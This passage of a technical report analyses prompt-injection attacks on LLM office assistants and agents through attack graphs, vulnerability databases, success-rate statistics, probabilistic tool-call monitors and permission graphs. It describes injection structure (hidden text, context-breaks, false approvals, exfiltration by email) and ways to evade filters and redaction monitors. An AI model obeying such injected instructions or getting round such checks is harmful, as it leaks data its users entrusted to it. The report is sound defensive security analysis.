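Another option is to list attacks by their structure. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into seven components, much as exploit developers divide a classical exploit, and labels each by its function. Suppose the outsider disguises the price-plan email as a supplier's delivery notice, with the instructions in white text on a white background. In the hidden text, the outsider first writes that the summary is finished, then claims that the manager has approved a price check, and finally tells the assistant to find the plan and email it to an outside address.

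| Component | What it does | In the price-plan email |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Gives the attack a harmless appearance and a reason to be read | The delivery notice |
| Delivery vector | Brings the text to the model, directly from the attacker or indirectly through other content | Indirect, by email |
| Concealment | Hides the instructions from people or filters | White text on white |
| Context-break | Makes the earlier task seem over, so that new instructions can begin | The announcement that the summary is finished |
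| Privilege escalation | Overcomes the model's refusals, or misuses permissions the agent already has | Misuse of existing permissions, supported by the false approval |
| Payload | States the attacker's objectives, in order | Find the price plan, then send it |
| Return channel | Carries the result back to the attacker | Outgoing email |

Not every attack uses all seven. For example, an outsider who wants the assistant to delete a file needs no return channel, and an attack with a visible instruction uses no concealment.

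McHugh separates the attacker's intent from the wording that expresses it and from what the product then does. If the outsider asks for "the new tariff sheet" instead of "the price plan", the two emails get the same label because the intent is the same. An analyst can also compare attacks that share no words. In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot with its own CVE number, a malicious email misused access that the assistant already had, as the price-plan email did, but the stolen data left through an image link that Microsoft's servers fetched. Blocking such links would have closed that route in EchoLeak but would not have affected the price-plan attack.

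The most useful fields for an attack graph are those an analyst can check against the system's configuration: whether outsiders can get text into what the assistant reads, which tools the assistant may use, and whether it can send anything out. If the attacker wants to steal a document and the assistant has no way to send it out, the attack path ends there, whatever the email contains.

The labels don't show whether the language model will comply. McHugh calls the labeling model descriptive, recommends recording a range of success rates with each attack, and leaves linking labels to success rates across models for later work. The main figure supporting structured labels comes from another team, whose different taxonomy raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%. McHugh notes that this doesn't validate these seven fields. The labels are also hard to apply to cases like the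 auditor's. An honest email and an identical fake would have the same carrier and delivery vector, so an analyst would have to know which was fake before calling the request a payload.

### A catalogue keyed to the model

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, stay closer to the CVE approach. To supply flaws to ATAG, their extension of MulVAL for LLM agents, they built the LLM Vulnerability Database (LVD). Three fields together identify a record: the attack procedure, the model version and the technique. The same procedure therefore needs a new record for each model on which it works. Two of the records look like this:

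| Field | Record 25 | Record 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack procedure | Phantom Exfiltration | System Prompt Exfiltration |
| Description | A malicious file in the documents a model consults takes effect when a trigger appears in a user's question | An injected prompt gets the model to disclose its system prompt |
| LLM version | Llama3-Instruct-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Vulnerability category | Sensitive information disclosure | System prompt leakage |
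| Tactic | Exfiltration | Discovery, exfiltration, privilege escalation, defense evasion |
| Technique | Poisoning of retrieved documents | Prompt injection |
| Tool type | Internal and external interfaces | External interface |
| Tool permissions | Read, write | Read, write |
| Impact | Confidentiality | Confidentiality |
| Attack success rate | 64% | Not available |
| Severity | Medium (4.0) | Medium (6.5) |
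| Source | The paper on the Phantom attack | The team's own attack on an email responder |

The vulnerability category comes from the list of common LLM risks kept by OWASP, a software-security foundation, and the tactic and technique come from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. ATAG turns record 30 into a fact that MulVAL can use:

```
vulExists('GPT4o-mini', 'System_Prompt_Exfiltration',
          'Prompt_Injection', 'C', _Severity).
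```

The `C` stands for confidentiality. A second fact states which model each agent uses. The flaw is now attributed to a model, wherever it runs, rather than to a program on a particular host as in the classical fact. The team observed this attack in one email application, with its own prompts and tools, but the fact applies equally to an agent using the same model with a stricter system prompt. Other facts can record a missing guardrail, but not the rest of the context on which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results depended. The schema also has no field for a fix, so a record stays in force until somebody retests the model and deletes the record.

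The larger problem is that LVD covers too few attacks. At publication it had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. That is just over one record per version on average, so a missing record is not evidence that a model resists an attack. The project's public page, *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, lists the same three papers and no releases, so it shows no sign that the database has grown.

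Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing LLM applications, has a much larger collection. Its *Language Model Security Database* had 985 research findings and 1,119 evaluated models in September 2026. One entry describes a jailbreak that repeatedly samples the target model's responses and uses them to adjust the attack. An entry like this records a method for producing prompts, and the prompts can differ for every model.

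### What ATLAS adds

ATLAS is a catalogue of the goals and methods of people who attack AI systems. It lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, with direct and indirect forms (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). In October 2025, MITRE added a triggered form and a technique for stealing data through an agent's own tools, which is how the price plan leaves the company (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE has kept revising the catalogue, up to release 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026).

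Gandhi and colleagues objected that ATLAS doesn't specify model versions or attack procedures. That gap matters to anyone who wants `vulExists` facts, but ATLAS techniques are attack methods, which belong in MulVAL's rules. An analyst can use them to identify indirect prompt injection followed by theft through a tool as a path worth modelling, but not to establish that a particular assistant will follow the instructions in a particular email.

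A company would have to test whether an attack written in ordinary language works on its own system. In May 2026 MITRE described new code for emulating attacks on AI systems, which it planned to release publicly. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, and the team running them can choose the model. The result would apply to that model in that application, with the prompts the team tried.

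## How can a step be given a probability when the model's output varies?

Suppose that in such a test the company sends the price-plan email to a copy of its office assistant 1,000 times, with the same inbox and the same request from the manager, and the assistant mails out the plan 20 times. An analyst could then write 0.02 beside that step in the attack graph, just as Singhal and Ou wrote 0.8 beside the secretary's visit to a malicious site. Unlike their figure, which was assumed, this one is measured. It still may not hold next week, or against an outsider who sends fifty emails, depending on what makes the output vary.

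### Sampling, context and version

The assistant can respond differently to the same text because software picks each token partly at random. If the outputs that send the plan have a total probability of 0.02, the assistant sends it in about one run in fifty. For a fixed model and context, this is an ordinary probability. The runs are independent as long as the assistant keeps no memory of earlier ones, and more runs give a better estimate of the probability.

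The company's test kept the context fixed, but in daily use the manager's wording and the other emails in the inbox change. Each context has its own probability, and the differences can be large. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface.

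The same change to a model can make attacks succeed less often in one setting and more often in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results for an earlier model, Opus 4.8, with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Extended thinking cut the share of successful attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser.

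The model version matters too. On the same coding test with thinking, the figure fell from 7.03% to 0.56% with Opus 5. A company may not know which version will answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes a classifier that can send a request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer instead. Versions also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release on November 9.

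Running the same prompt more times reduces only the uncertainty due to sampling. The company has to vary the context to learn about other contexts, and test again after the version changes.

### How earlier graphs weighted a step

Researchers put numbers on attack graphs long before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox. In 2007, Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, gave each step an "attack resistance", an estimate of the time and effort it takes. They combined the estimates like resistors in an electrical circuit. Steps that an attacker must take one after another add up. For two alternative routes with resistances *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined resistance *r* satisfies

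1/*r* = 1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂.

In their example, an attacker wants root access to a host and has three routes to it. All three end with the same buffer overflow, which has a resistance of 10. The direct route also needs a file-transfer trick (2) and a remote login (1), for a total of 13. The other two pass through an intermediate host and total 16 and 23. The combined resistance is about 11.9, lower than the easiest route's 13, because every extra route gives the attacker another chance. This figure is useful mainly for comparing network configurations and isn't a probability.

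An attacker who has exploited a flaw once has the tools and experience to do it again, so Wang and colleagues added a function that changes an exploit's resistance once a different exploit has succeeded. Because the function depends on successes, it leaves out most of what an attacker learns by rewriting a prompt, which comes from failures.

The circuit rule also treats every parallel route as a separate chance for the attacker. If fifty employees have identical assistants, each with resistance *r*, the rule gives a combined resistance of *r*/50, even if a wording that fails on one assistant fails on all of them.

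Later graphs, including Singhal and Ou's, replaced effort with probability, and ATAG attaches risk scores to attacks on LLM agents. The simplest way to combine probabilities is to multiply them along a route, and to calculate the chance that at least one of two alternative routes succeeds as 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are the routes' probabilities. Both formulas assume that events are independent. When events share a cause, as in Homer and colleagues' example, the analyst can add that cause to the graph. With a language model, the shared cause is whatever makes the model accept or reject a message, and nobody has a list of such causes.

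### Fifty emails at 2% each

Suppose the assistant obeys exactly one of fifty possible wordings of the price-plan email, and the outsider has no idea which. The first email has a 2% chance of working, whichever wording the outsider picks. The chance that at least one of fifty emails works depends on how the outsider words the other forty-nine.

| What the outsider sends | Chance for each email | Chance that at least one of fifty works |
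|---|---|---|
| One wording, picked at random and sent fifty times | 2% | 2% |
| A wording picked at random each time | 2% | 64% |
| Each of the fifty wordings once | 2% | 100% |

In the middle row the attempts are independent, so the chance that at least one of 50 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. In the first row all the emails fail for the same reason or all succeed, so retrying adds nothing. In the last row each failure eliminates one wording, so the outsider must eventually succeed. The attack success rate per email is 2% in every row, so that rate alone can't determine the chance of success over many attempts.

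An attacker may also raise the rate itself by adapting, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did when they had a model rewrite their emails after each failure.

Differences between contexts have the opposite effect. Suppose that each context has its own success rate *P*, and that repeated attempts within a context are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ. Plotted against *P*, this curve bends downward, so its average over contexts is never more than its value at the average rate:

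E[1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*P*])ᵏ.

If 2% of companies have an assistant that always obeys the email and the rest have one that never does, the average success rate is 2%, but sending a company fifty emails is no more likely to work than sending one.

Cryptographers avoid tying a system's security to a single attack, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI systems. It defines a game in which an adversary has stated abilities, such as seeing the model's internals, choosing part of the context or tampering with the training data. A system counts as secure only if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. A test can't establish this because it uses particular attackers. At best, an attack success rate is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. An analyst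 who writes a success rate beside a step should therefore also record which attacker produced it and in how many attempts.

### What the laboratories have measured

Few developers publish attack success rates by number of attempts. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic did, OpenAI gave a single score from a test with known attacks, and Google and Meta published no figures for repeated attempts.

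One of several tests in the Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026, draws on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In an earlier competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviors and several model families, which is direct evidence that models share weaknesses.

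For the newer benchmark, the testers selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many models, across 28 scenarios. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 succeeded 20.0% of the time. Independent attempts at 3.1% would have reached about 38%. Opus 5 went from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% at 15, again below the roughly 3% that independence predicts. (Comparisons between companies need some care. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have some.)

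Other tests in the card used attackers that refine their prompts. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had refined its prompts on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models, then made 200 attempts per scenario against each new model. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and its attacker optimized directly against the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. The last column of the table gives the average number of scenarios in which at least one attack would succeed if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

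| Test (model with thinking, no extra safeguards) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In the computer-use row, the clearest example, a rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13, so 0.54% is not the success rate for any single scenario.

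For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate would fall further below the prediction as attempts increase if some targets were easy to attack and others very hard.

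In all these cases, assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances. That would be reassuring if the test attackers were as good as any the company will meet. Anthropic argues that its tests favor the attacker, since a real outsider doesn't know the exact system and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a cautious outsider attacking one company, but less convincing for someone who can buy access to the same model and practice in private, as the coding attacker did with older versions.

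With the safeguards in Anthropic's "auto mode", which check incoming text and outgoing tool calls, none of the 1,290 attempted browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23% at 95% confidence. If the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count the 129 environments instead, which raises the limit to 2.3%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested. After 6,000 attempts at another prompt injection had failed, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

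### Bounding a risk without assuming independence

When the correlation between failures is unknown, an analyst can still ask how high the risk could be under any correlation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives a working method for doing this in Datalog, the logic language that MulVAL uses.

Their program is a reference monitor, which intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. The monitor determines the state the call would lead to and checks it against a security policy. If the state breaks the policy, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

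Existing monitors of this kind need definite facts, such as whether a file contains confidential data, but a classifier supplies only a probability. This is usually handled by setting a threshold for each fact. Suppose a policy forbids sending outside any text that depends on a message about a certain client. A classifier gives one earlier message a 0.45 chance of being about the client and another a 0.25 chance. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as harmless and the call goes ahead. But the chance that at least one message is about the client could be as high as 0.70, and it is 0.59 if the two are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep the probabilities until the end and compare only the final risk with a threshold.

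The method starts with marginal bounds. For each input fact *f*, the engineer supplies a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit *u* on the probability that *f* is true, regardless of the other facts. For a tool that failed *k* times in *N* independent trials, the upper limit can come from a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval:

*u* = *F*⁻¹(1 − α; *k* + 1, *N* − *k*),

where *F*⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution and 1 − α is the confidence level. With no failures this simplifies to 1 − α^(1/*N*), which gives the limits of 0.23% and 2.3% for the browser test above.

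### The file-redaction example

The paper's main example is an agent that prepares a file for an outside vendor. The agent redacts one document, combines the result with a second document, copies the combination to a new file and sends it. The risk is that the final file contains sensitive data. With the files renamed for readability, the facts and rules are these:

```
0.9 :: sensitive(report).
0.2 :: sensitive(notes).
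0.1 :: redactionFails.

sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(report), redactionFails.
sensitive(combined) :- sensitive(redacted).
sensitive(combined) :- sensitive(notes).
sensitive(outgoing) :- sensitive(combined).
```

The number before each fact is its probability, so the lower and upper limits are equal here. The rules pass a taint, in this case the label "sensitive", from file to file. A copy inherits the label, a combined file inherits it if either source has it, and redaction removes it unless the tool fails. The engineer writes these rules once for each type of tool, and the monitor applies them to each command as the agent issues it.

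The result is a derivation graph with the same form as MulVAL's logical attack graph. The redaction rule applies only when both of its conditions hold, whereas either of the next two rules is enough to make the combined file sensitive.

Three uncertain facts can be true or false in eight combinations, which the paper calls worlds. The rules determine whether the data leaks in each world, but the three probabilities don't determine how likely each world is. Two of the many possibilities are these:

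| Report sensitive | Notes sensitive | Redaction fails | Leak | Probability if independent | Probability in a worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.018 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.162 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.072 | 0.1 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.648 | 0.6 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.002 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 0.018 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | no | 0.008 | 0 |
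| no | no | no | no | 0.072 | 0.1 |
| | | | **Total leak** | **0.272** | **0.300** |

Both columns are consistent with the input probabilities of 0.9 that the report is sensitive, 0.2 that the notes are sensitive, and 0.1 that redaction fails. In the worst case, redaction fails only when the report is sensitive, perhaps because the tool always misses one type of data that the report contains. It also never fails when the notes are sensitive, so the two causes of a leak don't overlap and the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

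The method finds the worst case with a linear program, which maximizes a sum subject to constraints that are also sums. Its unknowns are the probabilities μ(*w*) of the worlds *w*:

- maximize the sum of μ(*w*) over all worlds with a leak;
- for each input fact *f*, keep the sum of μ(*w*) over the worlds where *f* is true between ℓ and *u*;
- keep every μ(*w*) at zero or above, and make them add up to 1.

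The solution is 0.300, so a company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this file. A monitor that assumed independence would compute a risk of 27.2% and send the file.

The difference is small in this example but can be much larger. Suppose an agent runs a redaction tool twice on the same file, and the tool has a failure rate of 0.1. The chance that both runs fail is 0.01 if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the tool misses the same item each time. The same applies to two different safeguards. Anthropic describes the two layers of its auto mode as failing independently, because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if they failed independently, but up to 10% if the same attacks defeated both.

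### A faster calculation that stays on the safe side

The number of worlds doubles with every uncertain fact, so the linear program soon becomes too slow for a monitor that has to return a result before each tool call. The researchers replace it with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices that standard software can solve in polynomial time.

The method first rewrites the derivation graph so that every derived fact depends on at most two others. For example, a rule with five conditions becomes a chain of rules with two conditions each. The method then tracks only the probability that each fact is true and that each pair of facts is true together, rather than the probability of every combination of true and false facts. This takes 21 numbers instead of 64 for six facts, and 820 instead of about a trillion for forty.

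The rules still hold exactly in terms of these numbers. Writing P for probability, the redaction rule becomes

P(redacted) = P(report and failure),

and the rules for combining files become

P(combined) = P(redacted) + P(notes) − P(redacted and notes).

The numbers go into a matrix **M**, with one row and column for each fact and one more for the constant 1. If the entries come from a real probability distribution, then *z*ᵀ**M***z* is the average of a squared quantity for any vector *z*, so it is never negative. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. The program searches for the matrix with the highest probability of a leak among those that satisfy this condition, the rules and the marginal bounds.

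An engineer who knows how two facts are related can tell the program that they are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. These statements involve the product of two unknown probabilities, which would make the problem much harder, so the program puts linear upper and lower bounds on each product.

The soundness theorem states that the semidefinite program never gives a lower risk than the linear one:

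*R*\* ≤ *R*\*_SDP,

where *R*\* is the exact worst case and *R*\*_SDP is the answer from the matrix. The proof is short. Take any distribution that the linear program allows and compute its pair probabilities. The resulting matrix satisfies every condition of the semidefinite program and gives the same chance of a leak. The semidefinite program therefore considers every case the linear program does, and possibly some matrices that no real distribution could produce. A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. If the monitor finds a risk below the company's limit, the exact worst case is below it too. The price is that the monitor may sometimes block an action that the exact calculation would allow.

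### How the method did on benchmarks

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 command sequences from Intercode-NL2Bash, a benchmark for command-line agents, and 377 agent runs from ATBench, a safety benchmark. They compared it with three alternatives: Praline, an earlier system that also handles correlated facts; a Monte Carlo method that simulates each case 10,000 times, assuming the facts are independent; and a deterministic monitor that applies a threshold to each fact. The table below shows the Intercode results at three limits on acceptable risk. Each cell gives the share of violations blocked, then the share of blocked actions that were violations.

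| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Praline | 100%, 97.9% | 100%, 97.9% | 100%, 97.1% |
| Monte Carlo | 60.0%, 100% | 70.2%, 100% | 63.6%, 100% |
| Deterministic | 71.6%, 98.6% | 70.2%, 100% | 93.9%, 96.9% |

On ATBench, the new method again blocked every violation. It blocked actions unnecessarily only at the limit of 0.8, where 98.3% of the actions it blocked were violations. It took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, while Praline took 1.0 and 7.2. On a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, both methods scored perfectly, but the new one was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

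These scores measure the quality of the calculation, not how many real leaks the monitor would stop. A "violation" was a case where the exact linear program put the worst-case risk above the limit, so the theorem already guarantees the 100% in the first row. The useful finding is that the faster program rarely blocked more than the exact one. The researchers generated the probabilities at random, added the final sending step to the Intercode sequences themselves, and left out cases too large for the exact program to solve.

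The Monte Carlo row also exaggerates the harm done by assuming independence. In that test, the simulation drew each probability at random between its limits, while the exact program could use the upper limit. When the researchers reran the simulation with upper limits, it blocked 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% of violations. Assuming independence still caused misses, but much of the original gap came from the random draws.

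Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If two files each have a 0.2 chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 0.36 under independence, but only 0.2 if they are always sensitive together. In a version of the Intercode test with strong positive correlation between files, only 60.6% of the actions the simulation blocked at the strictest limit were violations. The semidefinite program, which had the correlation as an input, reached 98.2%.

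### Can an attacker change the failure rate?

The method allows for any correlation between the facts but takes their marginal bounds as given. The attacker in the paper's threat model can plant text in what the agent reads, and knows the tools, the policy and the failure rates. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker can't affect how often a tool fails. They justify this by saying that the tool may see only input from trusted sources, or that its developers may have made it robust to the changes an attacker could make. They leave it to others to check whether either is true.

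The assumption is reasonable for some facts, such as whether a classifier judges the company's own price plan to be confidential, because no outsider can edit the document it reads. But an attacker writes the input to a filter that looks for prompt injections in incoming mail. If the filter missed 10% of malicious emails in the company's tests, that rate describes only the test emails, and an outsider can keep rewriting an email until a version gets through. The two filters in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment did little better than chance on emails written to avoid the phrases they look for.

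The redaction tool is somewhere in between. Suppose a prompt injection tells the agent to translate the report into another language before redacting it, and the tool recognizes sensitive phrases only in English. The outsider has never touched the report or the tool, but the tool's failure rate on that file is now close to 1. The taint rules still mark the translated file as sensitive, so the only error is the 0.1 probability assigned to a failed redaction.

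With the other two probabilities unchanged, an upper limit of 0.1 on the failure rate gives a bound of 0.3, and a limit of 0.5 gives 0.7. A limit of 1 gives 1, because the report and the notes can then cover every case between them. The theorem holds for all these limits, so an engineer who suspects that an attacker can influence a tool can set its limit to 1 and keep the guarantee. But the monitor would then block this file whatever the company's limit, which is no better than having no redaction tool. The method is therefore most useful for accidents and for tools that attackers can't influence, and least useful for the analyst's original question of whether the model will obey a hostile email.

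### A running trace and a graph drawn in advance

Monitoring an agent is also easier than drawing an attack graph. The monitor examines a trace, the sequence of commands the agent has issued so far plus the one it is about to run. From the trace, the monitor can identify which files the agent combined and where the agent would send the result. An analyst draws an attack graph before any of this happens, and has to allow for every sequence the model might choose. Solko-Breslin and colleagues find that even monitoring is hard when agents write their own scripts, because nobody can state in advance how an arbitrary program passes on sensitive data.

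Since the two kinds of graph have the same form, an analyst could in principle run the linear program on an attack graph. The analyst would then treat the model's choices as uncertain facts too. Suppose the company's mail filter misses at most 10% of malicious emails, and the assistant follows the instructions in at most 2% of them. With no assumption about correlation, the risk from one email is at most 2%, the smaller of the two figures. If the two failures were independent, the risk would be at most 0.2%.

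The bound grows quickly with the number of routes. If fifty employees have such an assistant and each receives one email, the worst case is 50 × 2%, or 100%. The paper reports the same problem for long traces that merge many uncertain facts, where the bound can approach 1 even if each fact is improbable. The bound is correct when nothing is known about the correlations, but it doesn't help an administrator decide what to fix first. To get a tighter bound, the analyst would need to know which attempts succeed or fail together, and the laboratories' tables contain only totals.

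## Whose permissions are used when an agent acts?

Even an exact success rate for the price-plan email would not show how much the outsider gains when it works, because that depends on which account the assistant uses. A classical graph specifies the account in a node such as `execCode(webServer, apache)`.

The account an agent acts under depends on how someone set it up. The office assistant acts under its user's account, so it can read whatever the sales manager can read. An accountant at the same company might build an agent that answers questions about invoices, connect it to the accounts database with her own login, and share it with all the staff. When a warehouse worker asks it a question, the agent queries the database under the accountant's login. The IT department might instead give several agents one shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and has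 enough access for all their jobs.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to any file in the directory `SYSX`, where it recorded statistics in a file called `STAT`. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. A user named `BILL`, the file in `SYSX` that held the company's billing records. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

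The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved this, because `SYSX` held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for `BILL` could not supply one.

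The office assistant is in a similar position because it uses the manager's permissions for the outsider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from the classical case. An agent's decision depends on a prompt and varies by chance, its authority may pass through a chain of people and programs, and the attacker's request arrives inside content such as an email. Tymshare's user, by contrast, had to enter `BILL` in the place meant for a file name.

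Capabilities would usually help the manager. If her request for a summary came with permission only to read the inbox, the assistant could neither find the price plan nor send it. But when she asks it to mail some files to a supplier, it needs permission to send them, and the supplier may be the attacker. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of the data can't prevent leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe.

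Researchers don't all define the confused deputy in the same way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term when the user who started the task lacks a permission that the agent has. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs, then

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can. The price-plan attack doesn't meet this definition, because the manager started the task and is allowed to read the plan. It does meet the broader definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), where injected content gets an agent to use legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. An analyst can find the salary problem by comparing the employee's permissions with the agent's, but in the price-plan case the manager's and the agent's permissions match.

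### Why a list of tools is not enough

The price-plan attack works only if the assistant can search files, can send mail, and reads text written by outsiders. An analyst could write a rule that requires all three conditions.

Even so, an ordinary script with the same permissions could be harmless. Suppose a script reads the manager's new mail each morning, looks up each sender in her customer files, and mails her a digest. Its code fixes what it searches for and who receives the result. The assistant's model instead produces the search words and the address from a context that may include an attacker's instructions, which gives an outsider a way to influence how the assistant uses the same tools.

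*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two kinds of control that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, while per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its values, may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three had capability gating by default, but none required a check on the values in each call.

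To demonstrate the gap, he replaced the model with a fixed output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code executed the call. A separate policy check that compared the account with a pre-approved list blocked the same call. Developers can add such a check, so the audit is evidence that the defaults are unsafe, not that every application built with these packages is flawed.

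Permissions can also grow when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the user's read-only restriction, and the finance agent makes the payment with valid credentials. The payment service can verify which program is calling, but not that the request came from an email. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question a requester's authority, which makes such handovers easier to exploit.

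### Attack graphs of accounts and permissions

BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps, builds attack graphs from permissions instead of catalogued software flaws. Its nodes include users, groups and computers, and its edges point in the direction of access or attack, as SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) explains. For example, if a company's service desk can reset Bob's password without knowing the old one, BloodHound draws an edge from the service desk to Bob. An attacker who controls a service-desk account can reset the password, log in as Bob and use all his permissions.

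SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* calls an edge traversable if an attacker who controls its starting node can gain enough control of the end node to use that node's outgoing edges. BloodHound's path search follows only these edges. BloodHound can represent permissions that are dangerous only in combination. For example, two permissions on a Windows domain, GetChanges and GetChangesAll, together allow an attack called DCSync, which copies the domain's password data. BloodHound stores each permission as a non-traversable edge and adds a traversable DCSync edge when an account has both. This works like the logical AND in MulVAL.

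BloodHound therefore already has edges that don't depend on software flaws and a way to combine permissions, both of which are needed to model an agent. It lacked a record of which account an agent uses.

### From an employee to the maker's account

In July 2026 SpecterOps announced an extension to BloodHound's commercial edition that covers agents in Microsoft's Entra, the directory companies use to manage their accounts. The company's own description of the product, *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), focuses on identity transitions, the points where an action starts running under a different account from the one that triggered it.

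These transitions can arise in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The person who builds an agent, called its maker, can connect a tool using their own credentials. Microsoft warns that users may then retrieve information or carry out actions that only the maker's account permits. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the alternative, an on-behalf-of flow, in which the agent exchanges the signed-in user's token for one that gives it access on that user's behalf.

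The extension uses an edge called `AZAgent_ActsAs` to connect an agent to the other account it uses. In Shamir's main example, a low-privileged employee can reach a sensitive resource in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, like this:

```
employee --may invoke--> agent --AZAgent_ActsAs--> maker
maker --has access to--> Azure resource
```

Azure checks the maker's permissions, so the employee's are irrelevant. Each setting may be reasonable on its own: the employee is allowed to use the agent, the maker connected it deliberately, and the maker needs the resource for work.

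In MulVAL's notation, an analyst could write the transition like this:

```
actsThrough(Caller, Account) :-
    canInvoke(Caller, Agent),
    actsAs(Agent, Account).
```

Unlike in the exploit rule, the caller takes over no program, and `Account` comes from the agent's settings.

The path can also start with someone who has no account. If a maker turns off sign-in, anyone with the link can use the agent, and if the agent also has the maker's credentials, anonymous callers can reach resources that normally require a login. Shamir points out that different teams may review these two settings and each find nothing wrong. In another example, an agent starts an automated workflow in Microsoft's Power Automate, and that workflow starts a second one with its own stored connections. The final access decision may then not depend on which employee made the request.

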